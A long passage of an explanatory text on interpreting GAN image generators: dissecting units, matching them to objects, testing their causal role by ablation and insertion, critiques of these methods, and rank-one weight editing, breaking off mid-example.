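In 2018 the researchers dissected all 14 internal convolutional layers of the living-room generator. In the first layer, only two units had any clear relation to an object, and both tended to match the ceiling. Units matched the widest variety of objects in layers 4 to 6, and many units in layer 7 still matched objects. From layer 10 onwards, units matched mainly materials, edges and colours.

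The first layer's poor result has more than one possible cause. Bau and colleagues described its representation as entangled, but its grid is also coarse, with only 4×4 positions that each cover 64×64 pixels of the picture. A unit on this grid can roughly cover a ceiling but cannot follow the outline of a lamp, so it might carry information about lamps and still get a low IoU. The last layers have finer grids but fewer units, which leaves fewer chances for a match. Their grids are more than fine enough to outline a sofa, so their lack of sofa units is harder to attribute to the measurement.

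The 2020 study found a similar pattern in a kitchen generator, where layer 5, with a 16×16 grid, matched the most object and part classes. Bau and colleagues also dissected VGG-16, a classifier with 13 convolutional layers trained to sort photographs into 365 types of scene. They used the same segmentation model and thresholds for both networks.

| Network and layer | Objects | Parts | Materials | Colours |
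|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen generator, layer 5 of 15 | 19 | 41 | 1 | 6 |
| Scene classifier, layer 11 of 13 | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| Scene classifier, layer 13 of 13 | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |

The classifier's figures count the distinct classes that its units matched, while Bau and colleagues describe the generator's figures as counts of units, so small differences between the rows mean little. The balance between objects and parts is still informative. The classifier's last convolutional layer matched more than twice as many whole objects as parts, whereas the generator's layer 5 had more than twice as many part units as object units. The large number of part classes available to match cannot explain this difference, because it was the same for both networks. The training photographs might explain some of it, since the generator was trained only on kitchens and the classifier on hundreds of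 kinds of place with many more kinds of object.

The object units also sit in different places in the two networks. In the classifier, units matched the most object classes at the end, just before the layers that combine them into a decision about the scene. In the generator, they matched the most in the middle, and the layers from there to the pixels matched progressively simpler things. Only this second half of the generator resembles a classifier in reverse, because a fully reversed classifier would have its best object units close to the latent vector, where the generator had almost none. The early layers hold the information about objects in a form that dissecting single units doesn't reveal.

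### Better generators have more matching units

In 2018 Bau and colleagues compared layer 4 in three versions of Progressive GAN from its developers, and found that units matched more objects, parts and materials as the pictures became more realistic. The first version was a baseline. In the second, the discriminator also received a statistic of how much the pictures in a batch vary, which helps it reject a generator whose pictures are too alike. The number of different kinds of object, part and material that units matched rose by more than 40%. The third version added pixelwise normalisation, a rescaling step between layers, and the number of units that matched any class rose by a further 19%.

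The 40% is an increase in the number of kinds of concept and the 19% is an increase in the number of units, so they don't show which change had the greater effect. The comparison also used one trained network per version. Without repeats from different initial weights, we can't tell how much of either increase came from the design.

Bau and colleagues also dissected layer 4 of a bedroom generator at a series of points during training. As training went on, more units matched objects, the matches covered more object classes, and the average IoU rose. The researchers took this as a sign that the generator was gradually learning the structure of a bedroom.

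The segmentation model complicates both comparisons because it was trained on real photographs and makes more mistakes on pictures that don't resemble them. It might miss some objects in the low-resolution pictures from early in training, even if units already matched those objects.

Poor pictures can also produce false matches. When researchers dissected an older type of GAN trained on bedrooms, they found units for "sky", "ground" and "building", because distorted pictures had confused the segmentation model. To detect such units, they generated 200,000 pictures, selected the 10,000 that activated a unit most strongly, and computed the FID between those and 50,000 real photographs. Ignoring units with an FID of 55 or higher removed the spurious labels, though the researchers noted that a suitable limit depends on the kind of picture. Since unrealistic pictures can hide real matches as well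 as create false ones, it isn't clear whether the segmentation model's errors exaggerate the progress during training or conceal some of it.

### Do people give the units the same labels?

Bau and colleagues checked the labels for the 512 units in layer 4 of the living-room generator. For each unit, between five and nine people looked at the pictures that activated it most strongly, with the active regions highlighted, and described those regions in one or two words. They gave 3,728 descriptions. For 201 units, at least half the people used the same word, such as "sofa", "fireplace" or "wicker".

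Dissection gave a label with an IoU above 0.05 to 154 of these 201 units. For 104 of them, the label was the same word people had used. Most of the others differed only slightly, for example "ottoman" where people wrote "sofa", or "painting" where they wrote "picture". In a second round, most raters accepted 149 of the 154 labels as accurate. Dissection gave no confident label to the remaining 47 units, in some cases because the segmentation model had no class for what people saw.

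The five rejected labels were not simply errors of the method. People called one unit a sofa unit because the 20 pictures that activated it most showed mainly sofas, but dissection labelled it "ceiling" because it was active mostly on ceilings across 1,000 pictures. Both labels fit the pictures they were based on. A unit's strongest responses can be a poor guide to its usual activity, and a single label doesn't show the difference.

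Relying on IoU can also lead to the opposite error, missing a concept that strongly activates a unit. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) describes a unit in a scene classifier for which "ocean" had an IoU of 0, even though ocean scenes were among the nine images that activated the unit most.

Raters accepted 149 of the 154 labels, but they judged only units on which people had already agreed. For the other 311 units, 61% of the layer, the check doesn't show how often dissection assigned a confident label or whether those labels were any good. An earlier check on a classifier, AlexNet, also covered only units that people had found interpretable, and it gave lower figures. Bau and colleagues reported in 2017 that raters found 71% of dissection's labels descriptive in the last convolutional layer, against 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the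 figures were 37% and 82%. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, add that the raters saw both kinds of label in random order and did not know which were which.

A more basic limit of such ratings is that a rater who sees only the pictures that strongly activate a unit can't judge how often the labelled object appears while the unit is inactive. The rater can judge only whether the pictures shown contain the object. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that is active for two dogs and a cat but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The labels "animal" and "pet" both fit all three active images, so they look equally good, but the IoU is 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal".

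Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 measures of how well a label fits a unit. In one test they removed half of a concept's labels at random, and in the other they added extra labels. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. IoU was one of the five measures that passed both. The researchers regard passing as a minimum requirement, so the result supports using IoU but doesn't settle how high an IoU has to be before we should believe a label.

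### Other generators, without a fixed list of labels

Most of this evidence comes from Progressive GAN and depends on the segmentation model's list of classes. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) tested the newer generators BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL without such a list. It compared their units with those of five image-analysis networks trained by different methods. It fed each generated picture into these networks and correlated the feature map of every generator unit with that of every unit in the other network, across all positions and 1,600 pictures. It kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five closest matches.

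The study grouped generator units that behaved alike and typically found about 50 concepts that the networks shared. For pictures of the tench, a fish, these included the fish and a person's head, hand and shirt, as well as contour, shading and skin tone. Units that match objects are therefore not unique to Progressive GAN, and some units that match no object still have consistent counterparts in other networks.

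This method avoids the segmentation model's mistakes, but it only requires units to be "among the five closest", with no minimum correlation. A person still has to look at the pictures and decide what each shared concept is, and can get this wrong. One concept looked like "hat", but when the researchers searched for latent vectors whose pictures reproduced the unit's activity, the pictures showed that the concept was the colour red.

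Another way to avoid a fixed list is to ask people for free descriptions. For *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), three people described each of 8,736 units in two BigGAN generators, as well as thousands of units in other networks. The researchers then trained a captioning network to describe new units. On classifiers, its descriptions scored between 0.31 and 0.38 for similarity to people's descriptions, where higher is better, while dissection's labels scored between 0.21 and 0.25.

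Part of that gap is inevitable, since a single word from a list can't express a caption like "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". Still, the gap suggests that units without an object label may correspond to something people can describe. But these descriptions are based on the 15 images that activate each unit most, so, like the ratings of the living-room units, they don't cover what the unit does in other images.

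### How good is a match of 4 or 5 per cent?

The table unit's IoU of 0.34 is exceptional and far above the cut-offs. If the two masks are equal in size, an IoU of 0.05 means that less than a tenth of each overlaps the other. A unit could also reach 0.05 by being active only on sofas, but on just 5% of all sofa pixels. Raters would still accept the label "sofa" for such a unit.

A unit can pass the 2018 cut-offs for a large object by chance. Suppose an object covers 15% of all pixels and a unit is active on 10% of them, with no relation to the object. They overlap on 1.5% of the pixels and together cover 23.5%, so the IoU is 0.06. The masks agree on 78% of the pixels, and the unit passes both tests. The 2020 rule is harder to pass by chance. If an object covers 10% of all pixels, a unit needs about 42% of its active area on the object to reach an IoU of 0.04, while only 10% would fall there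 by chance.

Errors in the segmentation model also make a perfect score an unfair standard. The model's average IoU with human annotations was 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials, so a unit that followed the true outlines of objects exactly could still get a modest score. In 2017, Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off altered the number of matching units in their classifiers but not the ranking of the networks. They also found that most matches disappeared when they replaced a layer's units with random mixtures of them, which would not happen if the matches were due to chance. Comparisons between layers and between networks are therefore more trustworthy than any single count.

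A unit with a low IoU can also be informative. One unit in the scene classifier had an IoU of 9% with aeroplanes. Bau and colleagues used its highest value in a photograph to decide whether the photograph showed an aeroplane, and they were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The same kind of test on unit 314 of the kitchen generator, which had matched a part of windows, used 800 generated pictures in which windows covered more than 5% of the area and 800 in which they did not. The rule "large window if the unit's highest value exceeds 8.03" was right for 78.2% of the pictures. The unit is clearly related to windows, but the rule was wrong for about 350 of the 1,600 pictures.

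Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, argued that such units should not be called detectors. In AlexNet, 59 of the 60 photographs that most activated one unit showed monarch butterflies. Those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 butterfly photographs, and 72 of the others did not activate the unit at all. In three classifiers, none of the units with the highest dissection scores for "bus" was highly selective for photographs of buses. The bus result is less decisive than it seems, because each photograph had only one class label, and a street scene may contain a bus without being labelled as one.

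Gale and colleagues mentioned reports of impressively selective units in GANs and wanted them tested in the same way. One of their measures adds the rule's accuracy on pictures with the object to its accuracy on pictures without it, then subtracts 1, so guessing scores 0 and perfect detection scores 1. The figures for unit 314 imply a score of 0.56. The butterfly unit scored 0.82, but Gale and colleagues still refused to call it a detector, because butterflies are so rare in the collection that over 99% of the photographs that activated the unit above its best threshold showed something else.

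If large windows were rare, unit 314 would also be a less reliable sign of them. Suppose the rule is right for 78.2% of pictures with a large window and for the same share of pictures without one. If only one kitchen in ten had a large window, the rule would flag about 78 of 1,000 pictures correctly and about 196 incorrectly.

The missed windows matter more for explaining the generator. With an overall accuracy of 78.2%, unit 314 could have missed up to 44% of the pictures with large windows. Bau and colleagues show examples of kitchens with large windows where unit 314 is inactive, and suggest that other units could produce those windows. Dissection alone cannot identify those units, so researchers have to change units and see whether the windows change.

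## Do those units cause the objects to appear?

In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015), Radford, Metz and Chintala tried to stop a generator from drawing windows. Their network, DCGAN, produced 64×64-pixel pictures of bedrooms. They drew boxes by hand around 52 windows in 150 generated pictures, then collected values from the second-highest convolutional layer, both inside the boxes and at random positions. To predict whether a position lay on a window, they fitted a logistic regression, which answers a yes-or-no question from a weighted sum. In 200 feature maps, a higher value raised the predicted chance of a window. The researchers removed those maps at every position and generated new pictures.

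Most of the windows disappeared, and some turned into doors or mirrors. The layout of the rooms stayed much the same, although the pictures looked worse. Radford and colleagues concluded that the generator had largely separated its representation of objects from its representation of the scene. But they did not report how many windows remained or a comparison with 200 other feature maps, so it is hard to say how much of the change was specific to windows.

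### Forcing units off and on

In 2018 Bau and colleagues made this kind of experiment measurable. They divide a layer's values r into the values of a chosen set of units U at chosen positions P, and everything else. The later layers, written f, then compute three pictures from the same latent vector:

$$x = f(r_{U,P},\ r_{\overline{U,P}}), \qquad x_a = f(0,\ r_{\overline{U,P}}), \qquad x_i = f(k,\ r_{\overline{U,P}})$$

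The bar marks the values that the experimenter leaves alone. The normal picture is x, the picture after ablation is x_a, and the picture after insertion is x_i. Insertion sets each unit to a high value k that suits the object. For k, Bau and colleagues used the unit's average value at positions where the object appears, weighting each position by how much of it the object covers. If a unit has the value 6 at a position that a door fills and 2 at a position that a door half fills, then k = (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.5)/1.5 ≈ 4.7.

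The segmentation model measures how much of the object each picture contains, and the average causal effect (ACE) compares the results:

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]}{\mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x)]}$$

Here s_c marks where the segmentation model finds class c within the region P, and 𝔼 averages over latent vectors and positions. Dividing by the object's normal area makes rare and common objects comparable. This table uses invented numbers to show how the formula behaves.

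| Units | Normal area | Area when forced on | Area when forced off | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree units | 10% | 16% | 5% | 1.1 |
| Door units | 1% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 1.1 |
| Units that can only remove trees | 10% | 10% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Units that can only add trees | 10% | 20% | 10% | 1.0 |

Without the division, the tree units would seem ten times as effective as the door units (11 percentage points against 1.1). One weakness of the measure, shown in the last two rows, is that it gives the same score to units the generator needs to draw trees and to units that can trigger extra trees but aren't needed. The removal experiments therefore measure the effect of ablation separately, as the share of an object's pixels that disappears.

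### Choosing 20 units out of 512

Objects tend to depend on several units, so Bau and colleagues needed a way to find good sets of units. A layer of 512 units contains about 4 × 10³⁵ sets of 20, far too many to try, so they instead gave each unit u a weight α_u between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly they intervened on it. Partial ablation replaces the unit's value r_u with (1 − α_u)r_u, and partial insertion replaces it with α_u k_u + (1 − α_u)r_u. For example, if a unit has the value 2, its k is 10 and its weight is 0.25, partial ablation lowers the value to 1.5 and partial insertion raises it to 4.

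Because the weights vary continuously, the search can improve them in small steps. It looks for the weights that minimise

$$-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \|\alpha\|_2$$

where the first term rewards a large causal effect and the second penalises large weights, with λ setting the balance. Each step uses new latent vectors and positions, and any weight that leaves the range from 0 to 1 goes back to the nearest end of it.

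The search uses the dissection results to set each unit's initial weight, which is the unit's IoU with the object divided by the highest IoU of any unit in the layer. *Visualizing and Understanding Generative Adversarial Networks*, a two-page summary of the project by Bau, Zhu and colleagues, shows a unit in the church generator that matches trees with an IoU of 0.32. If that is the highest in the layer, the unit starts with a weight of 1, and a unit with an IoU of 0.08 starts at 0.25.

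Most random positions could never show a rare object such as a door, so they would make a poor training set. Half the positions therefore come from places where the object is present, and half from places where it is absent but would appear if every unit in the layer were set to its value k.

At the end, the researchers keep the 20 units with the largest weights and set the other weights to zero. They chose 20 so that they could compare objects and generators on equal terms, and it doesn't mean that a generator uses 20 units per object. The penalty also does little to pick out a small set of units, because it is smaller when a given total weight is spread over more of them. It is 0.71λ for two weights of 0.5 and λ for a single weight of 1.

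### Trees go, tables stay

In 2020 Bau and colleagues ranked the units in layer 4 of the church generator by their IoU with trees, without searching for causal effects. They then ablated the top 20 units at every position. Over 10,000 randomly generated pictures, the area that the segmentation model labelled as tree fell by 53.3%. Ablating more units removed more of the trees. Buildings stayed in place, and the generator filled in the parts that trees had covered.

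Those 20 units are about 4% of the layer. If every unit contributed equally to trees, ablating them should remove roughly 4% of the tree area. It removed 53.3%, so the effect is heavily concentrated in the units that match trees. But 46.7% of the tree area remained, so the generator can draw many trees without these units.

For conference rooms, Bau and colleagues used the search to find a separate set of 20 units for each of five objects, then measured the effect of ablating each set on 1,000 random pictures. Ablation removed most of the people, curtains and windows. It made tables and chairs smaller and sparser but rarely eliminated them. *On the Units of GANs (Extended Abstract)* (2019), by the same group, says that tables and chairs lack "a simple causal encoding".

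The kind of room also mattered. The researchers ablated 20 window units in generators for five types of scene. Windows largely vanished from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms. In some scenes the windows only became fewer or smaller, or turned into paintings, much as DCGAN's windows had turned into doors and mirrors. The ablated units may make a bright rectangle look like a window, while other units still put a framed rectangle on the wall.

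Bau and colleagues hypothesized that an object is harder to remove when the generator has learned to include it in nearly every scene of that type. Conference rooms nearly always have chairs, but they may or may not have people in them. They added that building codes require bedrooms to have windows, a pattern the generator could have learned from the photographs. The hypothesis fits the results, but they proposed it after seeing those results and did not test it on new objects.

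The number of units involved might explain the same results. If the 65 sofa units in the living-room generator all contributed equally to drawing sofas, ablating 20 of them would remove less than a third of that contribution. Tables in conference rooms might also depend on many more than 20 units. Ablating larger sets would help decide between the explanations. If ablating 60 units removed the tables cleanly and left a believable room, the generator must already have been able to draw conference rooms without tables. One could also count how often each object occurs in the training photographs and check whether the most common objects are consistently the hardest to remove.

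### Units that cause visible defects

Generators also make mistakes, such as smeared patches and distorted walls, and Bau and colleagues looked for units that cause them. For each of the 512 units in layer 4, they looked at the ten pictures, out of a sample of 1,000, that activated it most strongly. In about ten minutes, they picked out 20 units whose pictures had obvious defects, and then ablated all 20.

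| Change to the generator | FID | Raters who preferred the changed picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | – |
| 20 defect units ablated | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units ablated | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The human figures come from 20,000 judgements by online workers, who said whether a changed picture looked more realistic than the original. Ablating random units left them split almost evenly, as if they were guessing.

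These FID scores are for 10,000 pictures that strongly activated the defect units, not for ordinary output from the generator. The 16-point improvement therefore applies to some of the generator's worst pictures, and the score of 27.14 can't be compared with those that other papers report for random samples. The selection doesn't explain the improvement, because the test with random units used the same pictures.

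This control is limited because the pictures had high values in the defect units by design, while 20 random units would have had more typical values, so setting them to zero would be a smaller change. A stricter control would ablate other units that are equally active in the same pictures. Even so, a large disturbance would probably make pictures worse, and these improved.

To automate the choice, the researchers calculated the FID of the pictures that activate each unit most and flagged the 20 units with the worst scores. They had used the same score to screen out false matches in dissection. Ten of the flagged units were among the 20 that people had chosen. Two random sets of 20 units out of 512 would share fewer than one on average, so the score is informative, but it misses half of the units that people chose.

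A unit with a poor FID may not cause defects, since the pictures that activate it most might just be unusual. In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) found a unit in layer 6 of a church generator that had the fifth-worst FID of 512 units, although its pictures looked natural. The discriminator's scores didn't reliably identify defects either, because the scores for defective and normal pictures overlapped.

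Tousi and colleagues labelled 2,000 generated pictures by hand as normal or defective, and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. In three Progressive GANs, 17% of church pictures, 39% of faces and 41% of bedrooms were defective. For each defective picture, they marked the regions that most influenced the classifier's output, and scored every unit by how much its activity overlapped with those regions.

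Ablating the 20 highest-scoring units barely changed normal pictures and removed some faults, such as a false shadow. It did not repair a hole in a church wall or a fault in the texture of a building. The texture fault disappeared when the researchers ablated 15 units they had picked by hand for it, so the automatic ranking had missed some of the units responsible.

Ablating more units corrects more defects but also does more harm. In one picture of a church, it shrank a stain in the corner but degraded the trees and the church itself. FID also rose steeply. Units that contribute to defects evidently contribute to sound parts of pictures too, so Tousi and colleagues weakened units instead of zeroing them. In each of the early layers, they multiplied the worst fifth of the units by 0.9(1 − D), where D is the unit's defect score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A unit with a score of 0.5 therefore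 keeps 45% of its value. In all three generators, this gave a better FID on defective pictures than ablating random units, the units with the worst FID or the units with the highest defect scores.

### Is zero a neutral value?

Ablation is meant to show what a generator does without a unit, but the later layers still receive a number from that unit, and zero is only one possibility. In a Progressive GAN, zero isn't the lowest value a unit can take, because the network shrinks negative values without removing them. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), a paper on language models, explains that zero is an arbitrary choice that can push a network far from its usual states. Replacing a unit's value with its average, or with its value on another input, keeps the network closer to normal. These replacements remove the information that varies between inputs and leave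 whatever is constant.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can change the output. The first is deletion, where the later layers lose information they needed. In the church generator, that would be the information that a tree belongs at a certain position. The second, which they call spoofing, is where the new value supplies false information. Zeros in the tree units might act as a strong signal for bare wall, or combine with the other units in a way that never arose in training, which the later layers then handle unpredictably.

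To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that changes the network's output least on average. The remaining damage is a better estimate of the effect of deletion. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, which had to complete sentences with the right person's name. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the average value and 17.7% as much as a randomly drawn value. Most of a typical component's apparent importance therefore came from the choice of replacement.

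The 11.1% does not apply to trees in a church generator, because both the network and the measurement are different. A language model's accuracy could drop because of any kind of confusion, but general confusion would be unlikely to remove the trees from church pictures and leave the buildings, as the ablation did. Spoofing could still account for part of the 53.3% if zeros in the tree units signal the absence of trees more strongly than any normal value does. The insertion experiments already use an average taken where the object is present, so a matching ablation would use each unit's average where the object is absent.

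Progressive GAN rescales the values at each position, so zeroing units has another side effect. Zeroing them after the rescaling leaves values with a smaller overall size than the network ever produces there. If the experimenter zeroes them before it, the rescaling enlarges all the other values. When the zeroed units account for a quarter of the sum of squares at a position, every other value there grows by a factor of 1/√0.75, or about 15%.

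Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that values that are each normal can form an abnormal combination. Suppose a network's natural states for some class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc, even though each number occurs in a natural state. They also found that three common types of intervention moved language models' internal states away from their natural distribution.

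Such a departure can be harmless if the later layers ignore the difference. It is misleading if the unnatural state activates a pathway that normally plays no part, especially if this produces the result the experimenter expected. The church pictures still look realistic after ablation, which is some evidence against this, but an unusual pathway could also produce a realistic wall. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), one group showed that an intervention on a language model can succeed through a dormant parallel pathway, and another disputed that this is common in practice.

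### Units that cover for one another

Spoofing can exaggerate the importance of units, but compensation by other units can hide it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a seven-billion-parameter language model, another layer increased its effect and partly compensated for the loss. If a generator behaves the same way, some of the trees left after ablation were produced by other units only because the tree units were off. The 53.3% loss would then understate how much the tree units contribute in the intact network.

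Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that anything switches on in such cases. Instead of deleting a component's signal outright, they changed it in steps on a scale λ, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. Between 1 and −1, the contribution of a later component r followed a nearly straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

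Suppose that own_r is 1 and γ_r is −3. In the normal network, the later component contributes 1 − 3 = −2, so it works against the answer. With the signal removed, it contributes +1. The contribution rises because the component was opposing the signal and stopped when the signal was removed, but an experimenter who compares only "on" with "off" would think the component had begun to compensate for the loss. Across four language models, 68 of the 81 later components tested responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it.

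In the church generator, one could lower the tree units to three quarters, a half and a quarter of their normal values and count the trees at each step. A steady decline in the count would suggest that the later layers respond in proportion to the units. If the count stayed the same until the units were set to zero and then fell sharply, ablation would be weak evidence of what the units do at their normal values.

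The size of a change to a GAN's units can greatly affect the result. In *Network Bending*, Broad, Leymarie and Grierson (2021) grouped the units of a StyleGAN2 church generator by the similarity of their feature maps. When they ablated one group in layer 3, the picture lost only a small piece of roof behind some foliage. When they multiplied the same group by 5, the trees disappeared and the church gained gabled roof sections on both sides. Broad and colleagues argue that ablation alone, which they identify as the method of GAN dissection, cannot reveal what units do because generators contain so much redundancy.

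The comparison shows that a group of units can influence a picture even if the picture hardly changes without it, but not that the group normally controls trees. Multiplying values by 5 probably takes the network far outside its usual states, and the group may mainly concern roofs, which crowd out the trees when the signal is extreme. The evidence is also a single published example, with no count over many pictures.

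Redundancy can also make ablation and insertion give different results. If either of two units is enough to produce a door, ablating just one has no effect because the other still works, but inserting either one into a plain wall produces a door. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in an idealised network, a component can be sufficient to change the outcome even though removing any single component doesn't change it. Showing both that turning a set of units off removes an object and that turning it on adds one is therefore better evidence than either result alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds two requirements for strong evidence: a simpler replacement for the mechanism must preserve the behaviour, and the effect must carry over to new examples. The tree experiments meet the second requirement but include no simpler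 replacement.

### Choosing the units and judging the result

A search for the most effective of 512 units will find some that look effective even if none of them is. If no unit had any real effect on trees, and each unit's estimate had a random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the 20 highest estimates would average about 2.2 points. The effect would vanish on new pictures.

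This objection is weaker for experiments on generators than for most experiments, because an experimenter can draw as many new latent vectors as needed. Bau and colleagues used the same 20 units for every picture, so they could not tailor the set to individual scenes, and they measured the effects on thousands of random pictures. The objection is weaker still for the tree result, because they chose those units by how well they matched trees, not by the effect of ablating them. In their work on classifiers, they also ranked units on one set of photographs and measured the damage on another.

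The search for causal effects finds 20 units that are good at changing the number of an object's pixels, but a different set might do nearly as well. Bau and colleagues report 53.3% for trees without giving a figure for 20 random units for comparison, as they do for the defect units. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes in a review of such work that a result can depend on the replacement value, the measure and the pictures used for comparison. A figure for one setting is therefore hard to interpret without controls in the same setting.

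The segmentation model is a more serious problem because it is used at every step. It determines which units match trees, guides the search for causal sets and measures the trees that remain. If it consistently misses some kinds of trees, testing with new latent vectors will not reveal the error. For instance, ablation might leave small, faint trees that the model often misses. Suppose the model detects 80% of the tree area in normal pictures but only 60% after ablation. If the trees actually shrank from 10% of the picture to 6.2%, the measured area would fall from 8% to 3.7%. The measured decline would be about 53%, compared with a real decline of 38%.

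The search could also exploit the segmentation model's mistakes, since it rewards any change that stops the model from detecting an object. Such errors usually depend on fine adjustments to a particular image, so using the same few units in every picture makes them unlikely, but only a different judge can rule them out. For the defect units, people compared the pictures and preferred the repaired ones 72.4% of the time. The published percentages for trees, people, tables and chairs all come from the segmentation model, supported by example pictures that readers can inspect.

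Broad and colleagues offer a partial check, because they grouped units without using a segmentation model and studied a different kind of generator trained on different photographs. For each layer, they trained a small network to compress every feature map into ten numbers, averaged these over 1,000 pictures, and sorted the units into a few groups with similar numbers. When they ablated one of the groups in a StyleGAN2 generator of faces, the eyes disappeared and the generator filled the space with skin. The groups were large, averaging about 100 units in the layers with 512, and Broad and colleagues show examples without counting how often the eyes disappeared.

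## How does a generator decide where an object may go?

In 2020, Bau and colleagues tested where a generator of church pictures would add a door. They inserted 20 door units at each of the 64 positions in layer 4 for 10,000 generated pictures, a total of 640,000 insertions, and used a segmentation model to count the new door pixels. Doors appeared easily on buildings, especially on top of a window, and almost never in trees or the sky.

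When Bau and colleagues tried to insert doors in 2018, most positions produced no door. Where a new door did appear, it matched its building in orientation and material. Inserting a door where one already existed could enlarge it.

In 2018 the researchers used units found in the search for causal effects. In 2020 they instead used the units with the highest IoU with doors and set each to the threshold of its top 1% of values. Both experiments produced the same pattern, so it doesn't depend on one way of choosing units.

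The segmentation model could have missed some doors in the sky, but the effect was also weaker there when measured inside the generator, without that model.

### Following the door signal through the layers

For this measurement, Bau and colleagues inserted the door units at one position at a time, across a sample of positions, and recorded how much each later layer changed. Some feature maps have larger values than others, so they divided each map's change by the map's usual magnitude. A change of 0.5 in a map whose values average 2 in magnitude counts as 0.25. They then averaged these relative changes within each layer.

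The change grew through the later layers and peaked at layer 12. In layer 14, the last before the colour channels, it was larger when the object was inserted near a building than near trees or sky.

Some of the growth is expected, because each convolution spreads the change to neighbouring positions and other feature maps. The insertion initially changes only 20 of 512 units at one of 64 positions, about 0.06% of the layer's values, so the average can grow even if no layer specifically amplifies doors. The difference between buildings and sky is more informative, because the insertion was identical in both.

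The architecture limits how far the change can spread. Each of the two 3×3 convolutions on the 16×16 grid extends its reach by one cell, or 16 pixels of the finished picture. Each finer grid also has two convolutions, which add 8, 4, 2 or 1 pixels apiece, depending on the grid. The total is 2 × (16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1) = 62 pixels, so whatever stops a door from forming in the sky after layer 4 must depend on layer 4 values at most about 62 pixels away. The later layers don't need to cover the whole scene, because the earlier layers have already combined information from all of it, and the other 492 units at each position can hold the result.

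Bau and colleagues wrote that later layers can "veto" a door but could not explain how, and at least two mechanisms would fit their results. In the first, a later unit might add a door signal d to a building signal b, subtract 1.5, and affect the picture only if the result is positive. On a wall, with d = 1 and b = 1, the result is 0.5 and a door appears. In the sky, with d = 1 and b = 0, the result is −0.5 and no door appears, only because the building signal is missing. In the second, sky units might have strong negative weights that cancel the door signal.

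Tracing the total change cannot show whether sky units cancel doors or doors need support from building units. An experimenter could test this by inserting the door units while ablating the sky units at the same position. If the sky units cancel doors, a door should appear, but if doors need support, it should appear only after the experimenter also inserts building units.

### Reading a layer as a memory

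Another approach is to look for such rules in the weights and try to change them. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, treated one layer of a generator as a memory that returns a stored value when it receives a key. The key k is the list of all the units' values at one position in the layer's input. The value v is the pattern that the layer adds to its output around that position. In a layer that turns 512 feature maps into 256 with 3×3 convolutions, a key has 512 numbers and a value has 256 × 3 × 3 = 2,304. If we arrange the layer's weights as a matrix W, the memory is just the multiplication

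$$v = Wk$$

This describes the same computation in a different way. The description is useful if similar keys occur at similar places in different pictures, for instance at the tops of towers, and if each value draws a recognisable shape. The researchers tested this by rendering small patches of features without their surroundings and comparing the results with crops of the complete pictures. An isolated patch usually showed the same object as it did in the full picture. By this test, layers 4 and higher in Progressive GAN and the middle layers of StyleGAN2 were suitable for editing.

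The patch test also bears on the door experiment. If the features at one place in layer 4 largely determine that sky appears there, an inserted door signal has to compete with other units at the same place, and the information that determines whether a door appears may be mostly local.

A matrix can store only a limited number of keys without interference. If the keys are at right angles to one another, each can have its own value, but 512 numbers allow only 512 such keys. With more keys, the memory can still minimise its total squared error:

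$$W_0 = \arg\min_{W} \sum_i \|v_i - Wk_i\|^2$$

Bau and colleagues treat the trained weights as the solution to this least-squares problem. Training did not actually solve it. If the stored values are whatever the trained layer returns, the error is zero for any set of weights, even random ones. The least-squares reading is therefore no evidence that training stores rules as pairs of keys and values. Its use is to specify an edit, which should assign a new value v\* to one key k\* and disturb the other outputs as little as possible. The solution is

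$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad C = \sum_i k_i k_i^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W_0k_*}{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*}$$

C records how the keys vary together. The direction C⁻¹k\* depends only on the keys, and the vector Λ sets the change in the output. The added matrix is the product of one column and one row, so it has rank one, meaning it responds to a single direction in the input.

For example, suppose a key has two numbers and a value has a strength for round outlines and a strength for pointed ones. Domes have the key (1, 0) and window arches have the key (1, 1). The layer draws both with round outlines, so both have the value (2, 0). We want to make domes pointed, with the value (0, 2), and keep the arches round. The calculation gives

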